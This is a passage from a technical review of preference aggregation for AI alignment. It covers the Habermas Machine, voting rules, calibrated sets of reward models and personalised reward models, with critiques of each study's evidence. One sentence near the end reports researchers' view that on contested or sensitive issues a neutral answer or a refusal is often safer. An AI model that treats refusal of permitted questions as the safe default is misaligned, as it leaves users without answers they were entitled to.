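Fine-tuning alone did not increase unanimity. Reranking seems to have helped, although the margins of error around the unanimity rates of 40.8% and 31.9% overlap slightly. Even the best system's statements did not win everyone's agreement on about 59% of divisive questions. Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody could present such a statement as the group's unanimous view.

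Judging whether a statement suits a group requires combining the members' ratings, so testing an aggregate also requires an aggregation rule. The researchers used two rules, the group's average rating and its lowest rating. The reranked statements won more often under both, so a utilitarian and someone who prioritizes the worst-off member can both accept the result, even if they disagree about which rule is right.

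Better writing could account for part of the gain, since reranking also improved the quality ratings. But the system also responded to what people wrote. For some statements, the researchers left out one or two of the group's five opinions without telling participants. People whose opinions the system used agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points more than people whose opinions were left out (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The two groups' quality ratings differed by only 0.10, which could be chance.

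A gap of 0.47 is less than half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree". It may be small because people who were left out often had opinions similar to those of someone who was included. The experiment also can't show how much the aggregation rule contributed, because leaving out an opinion can change both the drafts the language model writes and which one wins.

### Three rules with no reliable difference

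In a further experiment, Bakker and colleagues used the utilitarian, Nash and worst-off rules to select statements, then asked participants to rate them all. No rule's statements scored highest on the measure that rule was meant to maximise. Only one comparison clearly differed from chance, and it was the reverse of what was expected. The statements chosen by the utilitarian rule had higher minimum ratings than those chosen by the worst-off rule, which was meant to raise the minimum.

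Perhaps the rule matters little for groups and questions like these. On about half of the questions about familiar topics, the whole group was already on the same side at the start. Even a divided group may have one statement that everyone prefers. In an example from the paper, four people considered a ban on smoking in the home. They rated the reranked statement, which opposed the ban, 5, 7, 3 and 7. They rated the statement from the model without reranking, which supported a ban in homes with children, 4, 6, 2 and 4. All four preferred the reranked statement, so every rule would choose it. Even the third participant, who wanted a complete ban, rated the statement opposing a ban above the one supporting a partial ban.

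The researchers suggest that the utilitarian rule already raised the lowest ratings, which left the other two rules little room to do better.

Another possibility is that the drafts were too alike. All 16 came from the same language model, working from the same opinions. The worst-off rule can help a dissenter only if at least one draft suits that person better. If every draft were a version of X, with nothing like Y among them, all three rules would give the dissenter roughly the same statement. To help separate this explanation from the previous one, researchers could count how often the rules picked different drafts and have people rate all 16 for some questions.

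The reward model's errors may also have hidden a real difference. If its errors for five people are independent, averaging the five scores shrinks the typical error by more than half. The worst-off rule uses only the lowest of the five predictions, so the errors don't average out, and that prediction is often low partly by mistake.

Another problem is that the reward model's training did not fix one person's scores relative to another's, because every comparison came from a single person. Suppose the model scores X at 3 for one person and 1.5 for a second, and scores Y at 2 for both. The worst-off rule picks Y. If we add 5 to all of the second person's scores, the model still predicts the same choices for each person, but X now has scores of 3 and 6.5, Y has scores of 2 and 7, and the worst-off rule picks X. The utilitarian rule picks X both times, because the extra 5 points raise both totals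 equally.

Bakker and colleagues say they assumed, for simplicity, that scores were comparable. They could have given the reward model information about levels of agreement by training it to predict the seven-point ratings directly, though one person may still choose "somewhat agree" where another who agrees just as much chooses "agree".

These explanations are compatible, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It gives a developer decent evidence for reranking but none for any particular value of α. The rule could still matter, since a larger group with a badly affected minority might give a very different result.

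### Replacing the sum with an election

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented a successor, the Habermas Machine, in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement through discussion. It keeps the language model that writes drafts and the reward model that processes one opinion at a time, but combines the reward model's predictions by voting.

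The reward model's scores now only rank the drafts for each person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that adding scores requires the questionable assumption that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. Adding scores may also reward people who exaggerate. Rankings also avoid the problem of the extra 5 points, because adding the same number to all of a person's scores doesn't change their order.

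The Schulze method then picks a winner from the rankings. It counts how many people prefer each statement to each of the others. A statement that beats all the others head to head wins. If the majorities form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest victory.

Unlike Borda count, the Schulze method resists distortion by near-duplicate options. In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred A to B, but B won under Borda count because C, a slightly worse copy of B, was on the list. Under the Schulze method, A wins with or without C. This matters when a language model writes the options, since it can produce ten versions of the same idea. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the researchers chose the method for this property and for its resistance to strategic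 voting.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system wrote 16 drafts, simulated the group's vote on them and kept the winner. It did this four times. The group members then ranked the four winners themselves, and the Schulze method was again used to select one. After the members wrote criticisms, the system produced revised statements and the members voted once more. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

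The study's 5,734 UK participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, though the mediators were untrained and came from the same participant pool. Tessler and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and report that the simulated election was the main source of the high endorsement. This result is better evidence for combining prediction with voting than the modest gain from reranking in the 2022 study. It doesn't show that the Schulze method in particular is needed, because a different voting rule might have done as well with the same predictions.

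The reward model also predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model not specifically trained for the task. That comparison is from 2024, and newer general-purpose models may well do better.

PrefLib, a public library of voting data, includes the participants' own rankings of the four statements, so a researcher could now count how often Borda count, or a rule that protects the least satisfied person, would have chosen a different winner. This would repeat the 2022 comparison of rules with real votes instead of predictions, so errors in the reward model's final ranking would no longer affect the result. The four statements might still be too similar for a useful comparison, since Tessler and colleagues say the system did nothing to diversify its drafts beyond excluding exact duplicates.

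### How much the minority counted

The *Science* article also measured how much the minority influenced each statement. The researchers split each group into a majority and a minority based on members' initial answers to the question. They then converted the opinions and the winning statement into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. Finally, they estimated which weighted mixture of the opinions' embeddings came closest to the statement's embedding.

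Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted the minority in proportion to its size, while the revised statements gave it more weight than that. According to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*, the proposed explanation is that criticism of a proportionate first statement comes mainly from the minority, and the revision responds to that criticism.

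*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) finds that representing each person's preferences as a list of weights and then averaging those lists gives a minority less than proportionate influence on decisions, even when everyone reports their preferences honestly.

However, the embedding measures how much a statement resembles what people wrote, so a statement could repeat the minority's concerns at length and then recommend what the majority wanted. An average can also hide large differences between groups. If minorities had no influence in half of the groups and twice their proportionate weight in the other half, the average would still look proportionate. Chooi and colleagues object on these grounds and argue that a minority needs a guarantee that holds in every group.

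Participants' opinions shifted more often towards the majority's position than away from it, even though the revised statements gave extra weight to the minority. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge, so exposure to the majority's views doesn't explain the shift. Tessler and colleagues also report no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes of belief. The minority may have found the majority's arguments convincing once somebody had put them well. In The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an account of a public discussion with two of the researchers, Tessler says the shifts were small and opinions on deeply entrenched issues hardly moved.

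The shift complicates any test that asks people to judge the aggregate. A minority member who moves towards the majority will probably also rate the group's statement more highly, so the final rating reflects both how well the statement fits the person's views and how much the process changed those views. Asking people to rate the statement against their original written opinion could help separate the two.

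### A majority of three in a group of five

Chooi and colleagues object mainly that the Schulze method is majoritarian. In a group of five, three people who favour the same statement can impose it on the other two, however much those two dislike it. A perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this, since it would only predict the three votes correctly.

Resistance to near-duplicates can make matters worse. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters consider the neutral statements interchangeable and 51% prefer the insult, the Schulze method chooses the insult, because it treats the 99 neutral statements as one.

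They propose choosing from the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A coalition can block a statement if all of its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. The smaller the coalition, the larger that share must be:

share of alternatives preferred > 1 − coalition's share of the voters

A coalition of 30% of voters can therefore block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In the example with the insult, even 2% of voters could block the statement, because they prefer 99% of the alternatives, which is above the required 98%. The statements that no coalition can block form the core. To find a statement that is very likely to be in or close to the core, a developer can sample many drafts, then repeatedly pick a random participant and delete the remaining draft that this person likes least, until only one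 is left.

Chooi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing statements, using preferences that ChatGPT generated for a range of imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements well outside the core, while their own procedure reliably chose statements close to it. This supports the mathematics, but it doesn't show that real minorities would be happier with the results, because nobody asked real participants to compare the chosen statements.

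The veto also depends on what the language model tends to write. If 60% of its drafts were insulting, the 49% of voters who object would prefer only 40% of the alternatives to an insult, and they would need to prefer more than 51% to block it. Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. The Schulze method largely ignores how often an idea appears among the drafts, whereas under the veto core a coalition's power depends on that frequency. Either choice favours some people, and better predictions of people's rankings can't settle which is fairer.

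Neither method accounts for how much each person has at stake. Spang and Coeckelbergh raise this objection in *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, a letter responding to the *Science* article. As in the eighty-against-twenty example, people's choices don't show how much each of them stands to lose. Tessler and colleagues point out that a developer could adjust the voting rule to give minorities more weight. But a small group doesn't always have more at stake, and the developer would need another way to find out when it does.

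### Should a group be looking for agreement?

Other critics question whether consensus should be the goal. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement and reduces participants to writing and rating opinions, alone and in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation to be organised around consensus.

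If these critics are right, high endorsement is weak evidence that the system has worked. A vague statement can get everyone's approval by avoiding the question that divides them, and people may gain more from an argument that ends in clear disagreement. At the public discussion in 2025, Tessler conceded that the method is "minimally deliberative" and loses some of what face-to-face discussion provides.

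Tessler and colleagues later replied that common ground can include a shared account of where people disagree, such as a statement that the group accepts one point and is divided on another. They also say participants should treat the machine's statements as proposals they can criticise or reject. This answers part of the objection, since the group keeps the final decision. Voting on four statements, with the option to reject them all, gives the group some protection against bad predictions. The group loses that protection if a developer uses the simulated election alone to save time.

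A fair vote requires the reward model to be about equally accurate for everyone, but Tessler and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest showing participants their own predicted rankings so that participants can correct mistakes. This would catch errors that an average accuracy figure hides, but it wouldn't help if people deliberately misrepresented their views. The researchers acknowledge that the system assumes sincere input and that repeated use might teach some people how to manipulate it.

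In larger groups, correct predictions can also combine to produce a statement that most people oppose. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. If a majority of six out of ten prevailed at every stage, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 well-placed residents could decide the outcome for all 1,000. The reward model could predict every vote correctly, and a survey of the ten people at a winning table might find most of them satisfied. Only a survey of all the residents, or a random sample of them, would show that most opposed the final statement.

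## Sets of reward models that match how annotators split

The Habermas Machine and the other methods described so far reduce people's preferences to a single score, ranking or statement. A developer could instead keep several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) shows how to train such a set. Unlike a distributional reward model, each model in the set gives every response a single score. The developer can train a separate chatbot on each reward model. The method uses only how annotators split on each comparison, so it doesn't require their identities or the groups they belong to.

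### Matching a 60–40 split

Each reward model in the set has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set's predicted vote share for response A is the total weight of the models that score A above B. Its calibration error is the average of

(predicted share − actual share)²

over random prompts and random pairs of responses. A set is pairwise calibrated to within ε if this error is at most ε.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A single reward model can only predict 100% or 0%, depending on which response it scores higher, so its squared error is at least 0.4² = 0.16. A set of two models predicts 60%, with no error, if a model with weight 0.6 scores A higher and a model with weight 0.4 scores B higher.

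This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Answering "50%" every time is no longer enough, unless people really do split evenly on every comparison.

The minimum of 0.16 applies only if we treat the single model as deterministic and ignore the size of the gap between its scores. A Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 0.41 gives A a 60% chance, which matches the annotators' split. A set of models is more useful when no single list of scores fits all the vote shares, as in the earlier example where 60% of people ranked three responses A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A.

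| Predictor | Average squared error over the three pairs |
|---|---|
| Best single deterministic model | 0.107 |
| Probabilities from the fitted Bradley-Terry model | 0.031 |
| Two models weighted 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 |

Halpern and colleagues use the deterministic reading because a chatbot trained with a weak penalty for drifting from the original chatbot nearly always prefers the higher-scoring response. Under a stronger penalty, this reading can be badly wrong. Suppose the original chatbot produces A nine times as often as B, and one reward model scores B 1 point higher. At β = 1, a chatbot trained on that reward model still produces A more than three times as often as B, although the reward model counts as a vote for B in the calibration error.

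### Four theorems about calibrated sets

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard, even for a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and known vote shares. Such a set always exists if the vote shares come from people with consistent rankings, and for ten responses it needs at most 46 models. But some tables of vote shares can't come from any mixture of rankings, for instance if everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An efficient method for finding calibrated sets could also be used to tell which tables are possible, and Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do that unless P = NP.

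Approximate calibration needs few models, however large the population is. If a developer copies the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators into k equally weighted reward models, the set works like an opinion poll of k people, and its expected squared error is at most 1/(4k). Some set of about 1/(4ε) models must therefore have a squared error of ε or less. For a squared error of 0.01, a typical miss of 10 percentage points, 25 models are enough. This proves that a good small set exists, but a developer can't build it this way without knowing each annotator's full preferences.

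An average squared error of 0.01 may also be less impressive than it sounds, because a single model that doesn't represent the minority at all can reach it. In the population of 80 and 20 from the first section, the two groups disagree on 25% of comparisons. A model that always sides with the majority is off from the vote share by 20 percentage points on those comparisons and exact on the rest, so its average squared error is 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.

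The third theorem concerns models with extreme preferences. Halpern and colleagues give each model a disagreement score, the chance that it disagrees with a random annotator about a random comparison. For a chosen multiplier c of at least 2, they count a model as extreme if its score exceeds

c × (lowest possible score) + (c + 1)√ε

Extreme models carry at most 1/(c − 1) of the total weight, and a developer can remove them all while keeping the error at or below (√ε + 1/(c − 1))².

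Suppose the lowest possible score is 5%, ε is 0.0025 and c is 5. A model is then extreme if it disagrees with a random annotator more than 55% of the time. Extreme models carry at most a quarter of the weight, but removing them could raise the error to 0.09, a typical miss of 30 percentage points instead of 5. The guarantee is even weaker when people disagree a lot. On MultiPref, where the average majority is 63%, every possible model disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. With c at 2.7, the cutoff is about 100%, so no model can be extreme. With a smaller c, extreme models could carry more than half the weight under the theorem.

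A reward model can also disagree with annotators often without having harmful preferences. In the population with a majority of 80 people and a minority of 20, a model that matches the minority disagrees with a random annotator 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a model that matches the majority. If calibration is perfect and c is 3, the minority's model counts as extreme, and removing it would leave no model that represents those 20 people.

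Finally, calibration generalises from a sample. With enough comparisons, the measured error comes close to the true error plus a constant, which arises because each comparison has only a few annotators. If the population splits evenly and four people vote, even a perfectly calibrated set has an expected measured error of 0.0625 on that comparison. The constant is the same for every set, so a developer can still tell which set is better. But the proof assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the population, so it doesn't cover groups that the sample misses.

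### Training one model at a time

Optimising all the models and weights together would take too much computation, so Halpern and colleagues add models one by one.

1. Train the first model on vote shares instead of majority labels, minimising squared error.
2. For each comparison, subtract the set's predicted share from the actual share. The difference is the residual.
3. Train a new model to predict the residuals, leaving the earlier models unchanged.
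4. Add the new model and recalculate all the weights to minimise the error on the training data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the set reaches a chosen size or its error on validation data stops falling.

Suppose again that 60% of people prefer A. The first model scores A higher, so the set predicts that 100% prefer A. The residual is −0.4 if the data list A first and 0.4 if they list B first. The new model can only output values between 0 and 1. It comes closest to both residuals by giving A a 10% chance, which means scoring B higher. Weighting the first model 0.6 and the new one 0.4 then removes the error.

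Now suppose everyone prefers A and the first model scores A higher. The residual is zero in both orders, so the new model comes closest by giving A a 50% chance and doesn't learn from this comparison that everyone prefers A. Halpern and colleagues describe each model in a calibrated set as a coherent viewpoint, and each one does rank the responses consistently. But training makes the later models correct the earlier ones' errors, so their rankings need not resemble any actual person's preferences.

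### Beating the best deterministic model

Halpern and colleagues trained eight models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta. They tested the sets on held-out prompts but not on held-out annotators.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Votes per comparison | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people on average | 74% |
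| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 people on average | 84% |

The ten "annotators" in PersonalLLM are existing reward models, not people, so it tests whether a set of reward models can imitate other reward models. Reddit TL;DR contains people's choices between summaries of online posts.

The researchers compared their sets with a hypothetical deterministic model that always picks the majority's answer, even on the test comparisons. No single deterministic model can have a lower error than this one. Sets of only two to four models did have a lower error, and the improvement tapered off at around six models.

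The floor is demanding in one respect, because the imaginary deterministic model is given every majority in advance. But a set can sometimes beat it without learning anything. For example, a set of two equally weighted models that always rank responses in opposite orders predicts 50% for every comparison. If the majority share is x, this set's squared error is (x − 0.5)², and the deterministic model's is (1 − x)². The deterministic model's error is larger by 0.75 − x, so the uninformative set has a lower average error if the average majority share is below 75%.

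The uninformative set would beat the floor by about 0.12 on MultiPref and by about 0.01 on HelpSteer2, so beating the floor on those datasets is weak evidence that a set has learned where people disagree. The result on Reddit TL;DR is the best evidence from human votes, because the uninformative set would miss the floor there by about 0.09. A more useful experiment would compare the sets with a constant prediction of 50% and with the probabilities from one Bradley-Terry model. The second comparison would show whether predicting vote shares requires several models.

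Halpern and colleagues reject accuracy as a measure for this task, though many papers on pluralistic alignment report it. Accuracy measures how often a model picks the majority's answer, so it treats a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split. A set of models that predicts 99% for both could be perfectly accurate while misrepresenting one of them by 48 percentage points. The researchers also can't test whether the models predict each person's choice, because without annotators' identities they can't tell whose choice a given model should match. Their reasons seem sound, but the calibration error they use instead isn't evidence that the set predicts any individual well either.

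Each model in a set ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed noticeably between models in the same set, though least for Reddit TL;DR. These differences could reflect different human preferences or just the errors of weak models.

In the published examples, the models' preferred responses differ mostly in style. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five models in a set favoured cautious, neutral responses that varied in tone, length and emphasis. When the prompt asked for the most difficult sport, the first and fifth models apparently picked the same response. All the candidate responses came from one language model, so there may have been few real alternatives to choose from.

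### The same dissenters or different ones?

Suppose 100 people make two comparisons, and each splits 80–20. The 20 dissenters could be the same people both times or different people.

| Population | Side with the majority both times | Dissent only the first time | Dissent only the second time | Dissent both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dissenters | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Different dissenters | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

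A set of two models, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, can reproduce the first population, and a set of three, weighted 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, can reproduce the second. Both sets predict 80–20 on both comparisons, so both are perfectly calibrated for both populations. More annotators or more accurate vote shares won't help a developer choose between them.

The difference matters more over many comparisons. Suppose ten comparisons each split people 80–20, and a chatbot always gives the majority's answer. If the dissenters are always the same, 20% of people never get the answer they want. If everyone dissents on two of the ten, each person gets the answer they want eight times. Only the first population contains a lasting minority, but the vote shares are the same in both, so good calibration doesn't show that a set of reward models represents such a minority. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that anonymous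 choices can't be used to tell lasting disagreement from momentary changes of mind, so even a single vote share is ambiguous.

Halpern and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true mixture of preferences from vote shares, and they aim only for a set of reward models that matches those shares. Their proof about small sets involves copying individual people's complete preferences, which would preserve, at least roughly, which people dissent together. Their training method uses only vote shares, so nothing in it encourages the set to preserve this pattern.

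A developer could check whether the same people dissent repeatedly by recording which annotator made each choice. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues train a model on pairs of comparisons from the same annotator to predict how likely one person is to make two given choices (*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2025). They use it to estimate how much people's preferences vary, but the same data could test a calibrated set. In the example above, the chance that a random person dissents both times is 20% in one population and zero in the other. The developer could compare this chance with the total weight of the models that side with the dissenters both times.

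### Three ways to use a set

In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh present a calibrated set of reward models as an alternative to using one aggregate reward to represent everyone. The developer still has to decide what each user sees, and Halpern and colleagues suggest three options. Suppose the set for the college-application chatbot has a model with weight 0.8 that favours leaving out the Pell Grant and a model with weight 0.2 that favours mentioning it.

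The chatbot could show every user an answer from each model, or combine the answers into one statement. Either way, all users would learn about the grant. A list gives each model's answer the same space, so the weights the developer calibrated have no effect. A combined statement raises the questions about consensus from the previous section.

The chatbot could instead choose the model that best fits what a user says they want. This depends on describing each model correctly, which calibration doesn't test. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size that choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A system that swaps the groups still correctly predicts 50% overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A developer who swapped the descriptions of two equally weighted models would make the same mistake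 without changing the calibration error.

The third option is to pick a model at random for each request, with probability equal to its weight. Across all users, 20% of the relevant answers would mention the grant, but many of those would go to people who don't need it. Users in the majority would get the answer they prefer 80% of the time, and users in the minority 20% of the time. Overall, users would get their preferred answer 68% of the time, compared with 80% if the chatbot always gave the majority's answer, though the minority would then never get theirs. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a user encounters individual responses, not the distribution across all users.

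Two perfectly calibrated sets can also produce different answers when the chatbot picks a model at random and gives the response that the model ranks first. In an earlier example, two populations split 50–50 on every pair of the options a, b and c. In the first population, all six rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank the options a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. A set that copies the first population produces b a third of the time, while a set that copies the second never produces it.

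Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove more generally that vote shares on pairs don't determine how many people rank each response first. The vote shares only narrow the range, which here is 0% to 50% for b. No method that uses only these vote shares can therefore guarantee that each response's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. Kim and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee, that the probability is at least some fraction of that share.

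Each of the three options could be reasonable in some settings. Showing several answers suits a question about policy, and random selection suits story writing, where variety is welcome. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than trying to mirror the population. Shirali and colleagues regard how to combine preferences as a social and policy question. Calibration can't settle that question, because the set has the same calibration error whichever option the developer picks.

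### Asking what ten people would prefer

Collecting many votes on every comparison is expensive. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response. They averaged the three estimates for each of 150 comparisons and used the averages to test reward models. An annotator who prefers one response can still report that only two in ten people would agree, so three estimates can describe a divided population in more detail than three votes.

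However, the estimates show what annotators believe about other people. If none of the three knows that poorer students need information about the Pell Grant, all of them may underestimate how many people want it. The researchers say the question gave more reliable results than asking annotators for their own preferences, but a direct test would compare the estimates with the votes of a large sample.

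They did not use this question to collect training data. For each training comparison, they sampled ten judgments from Llama-3 70B, another Meta language model, and converted them into a margin

m = |number that favour A − 5| / 5

The margin is 1 if all ten judgments agree, 0.4 if they split 7–3, and 0 if they split evenly. During training, the researchers subtracted it from the gap between the chosen response's score and the other response's score, so reaching the same loss requires a larger gap when the judgments are unanimous. This still produces one reward model with one score per response, but the gaps between scores should be larger where people are likely to agree.

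On 106 comparisons whose prompts allowed several correct answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and the human estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626, and the average difference between predicted and estimated shares fell from 26.3 to 23.4 percentage points. On the 44 comparisons with a single correct answer, the correlation barely changed. The gains are modest and the test is small. The ten judgments came from one language model, so they measure how much its answers vary from sample to sample, which may differ from how much people disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic judgments could misrepresent some users and that their method doesn't settle how to represent minorities fairly.

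Like vote shares, annotators' estimates for separate comparisons don't show whether the same people dissent each time. If annotators say that eight people in ten would prefer A to B and eight in ten would prefer C to D, the two dissenters in each comparison could be the same people or different ones. A developer could ask annotators how many of the ten would dissent both times, but they may find that much harder to guess.

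## Personalised reward models tested on new users and used as simulated voters

Few people will compare hundreds of responses to teach a chatbot their tastes, so a reward model fitted to one person has to learn mostly from other people's data. A developer can use the model's predictions to tailor answers to that person or, where everyone must get the same answer, count the predictions as that person's votes.

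### Shared components and personal weights

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, gives every response several scores instead of one. Each score comes from a component that all users share, and each user has a set of weights that are never negative and add up to 1. With B components, user i's reward for response y to prompt x is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y)

The idea comes from recommender systems. Bose and colleagues first learn the components and weights together from the choices of seen users. For a new user, they hold the components fixed and look for the weights that make that user's few choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula.

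Suppose there are two components, one that favours detail and one that favours brevity (though real components have no labels). On some prompt, the first scores a long answer 2 points above a short one, and the second scores it 1 point below. For a user with weight w on detail and 1 − w on brevity, the gap is 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1. A user with a weight of 0.8 on detail should pick the long answer 80% of the time, and a user with a weight of 0.1 only 33% of the time.

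If a new user picks the long answer once, the best-fitting weight is 1, as if this person cared about nothing but detail. If they pick it in two out of three similar comparisons, it is 0.56. A model with few components has few weights to estimate, so a handful of choices can be enough.

But the weights can only combine the scores the components give. If both components score A above B, LoRe predicts that every possible user will prefer A, and a new user who prefers B cannot change this prediction by making more choices. Such errors are most likely for people whose preferences were rare or absent among the seen users.

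Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network that takes a person's choices as input and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden description of that person. The reward model takes this description as an extra input. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a starting point shared by all users unless the choices justify moving it. Because the output is a distribution, the system can estimate its uncertainty about a person and select the most informative question to ask next.

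PAL, a framework for pluralistic alignment, represents each user as an ideal point in a space of responses and gives higher rewards to responses closer to that point. The ideal point is a weighted mixture of several prototypes. One version of PAL has the same mathematical form as LoRe.

Poddar and colleagues also noticed that the rewards their method learned for different users could have very different scales, because a comparison shows only which response a person prefers. They put the rewards on a bounded scale to make training easier, but the rescaled rewards still don't show how much each user has at stake.

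### How much does personalisation gain?

Bose and colleagues compared the three methods with a pooled Bradley-Terry model. All four used the same frozen language-model features. The table shows accuracy on unseen users after each personalised method had received a few of those users' choices.

| Unseen users | Choices from each | Pooled | Variational | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
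| Simulated, fairly similar | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

Personalisation helped more when the simulated users differed more, as expected. But the simulation favours LoRe, because each simulated user's reward is a weighted mixture of the same ten reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes.

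The results for real people are more informative and less consistent. On Reddit TL;DR, LoRe beat the pooled model by 6.2 percentage points when each seen user had supplied 100 choices and by 2.4 points when each had supplied 150, so the gap narrowed with more training data. The test had only 20 unseen users.

The 10-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four choices per person. Some of the gain must come from personalisation, because LoRe's accuracy rose as new users supplied more choices. The researchers could measure how much by giving every new user the average weights of the seen users. This would produce a single model of the same form as the pooled one, so any advantage it had over the pooled model would not come from personalisation.

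Results on PRISM also show why testing on unseen users matters. LoRe was 71.0% accurate on both seen and unseen users. PAL was almost as accurate on seen users, at 70.8%, but fell to 59.0% on unseen ones. A developer who tested only on new comparisons from seen users would have thought the two methods equally good.

Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a model adapts. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained reward models with several components, called experts, and a router that weights them for each prompt. Ordinary training produced experts that behaved almost identically. Training that encouraged them to specialise lowered accuracy on one dataset from 72.9% to 70.2%. But on a separate personalisation test, 50 examples improved the specialised model by 25.8 points and the ordinary one by 9.6.

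All these tests use responses that somebody has already judged. Bose and colleagues point out that researchers with an old dataset can't ask its users about newly generated responses. Studies often use a language model to judge those responses instead, but the model may itself favour majority tastes.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular person wants from an answer. Its 2,830 questions, on the arts, lifestyle and society, come from a dataset that lists the asker's personal requirements for each question. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote one answer that met the requirements and one designed to avoid them. A reward model gets a question right if it scores the first answer higher.

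The best model, also Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, when it saw only the question and the two answers. This success can't come from knowing the person, and Ma and colleagues attribute it to the overlap between personal requirements and ordinary good advice. When the model also received the list of requirements, its accuracy rose to 98% to 99%.

The answers also differed slightly in general quality. For questions about society, human raters gave the preferred answers an average of 4.97 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the others 4.30. The gap on personal requirements was much larger, 4.93 against 1.49, but a model could still get some pairs right by picking the generally better answer. The askers never chose between the two answers, so the benchmark measures how well a model applies a written list of requirements, which may not lead to the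 answer the asker would have picked.

Ma and colleagues also trained several reward models on other people's choices and gave them a summary of each asker. These are their accuracies, averaged over the three topics:

| Method | Starting from a 3-billion-parameter model | Starting from an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68.5% | 61.1% |
| Group preference optimization | 66.1% | 65.3% |
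| Variational preference learning | 56.3% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 52.7% | 55.3% |

Bradley-Terry came first with the smaller language model and third with the larger one, so the results don't support a general claim that personalised methods beat it. The researchers also couldn't use those methods quite as their inventors intended, because the benchmark has one question per person. They had to replace past choices with written descriptions.

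The benchmark's main claimed advantage is that its scores predict how well a reward model will work in practice. To test this, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to improve a small chatbot, first by best-of-16 sampling and then by reinforcement learning. A language model judged how well the chatbot's answers met each asker's requirements. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models had a correlation with the ranking of the resulting chatbots of 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

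Both figures are higher than those for an earlier benchmark, but they don't justify the researchers calling the benchmark a faithful predictor. Two random rankings of six items have a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The researchers reply that they measured each reward model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs. That makes the accuracies precise but doesn't increase the number of reward models.

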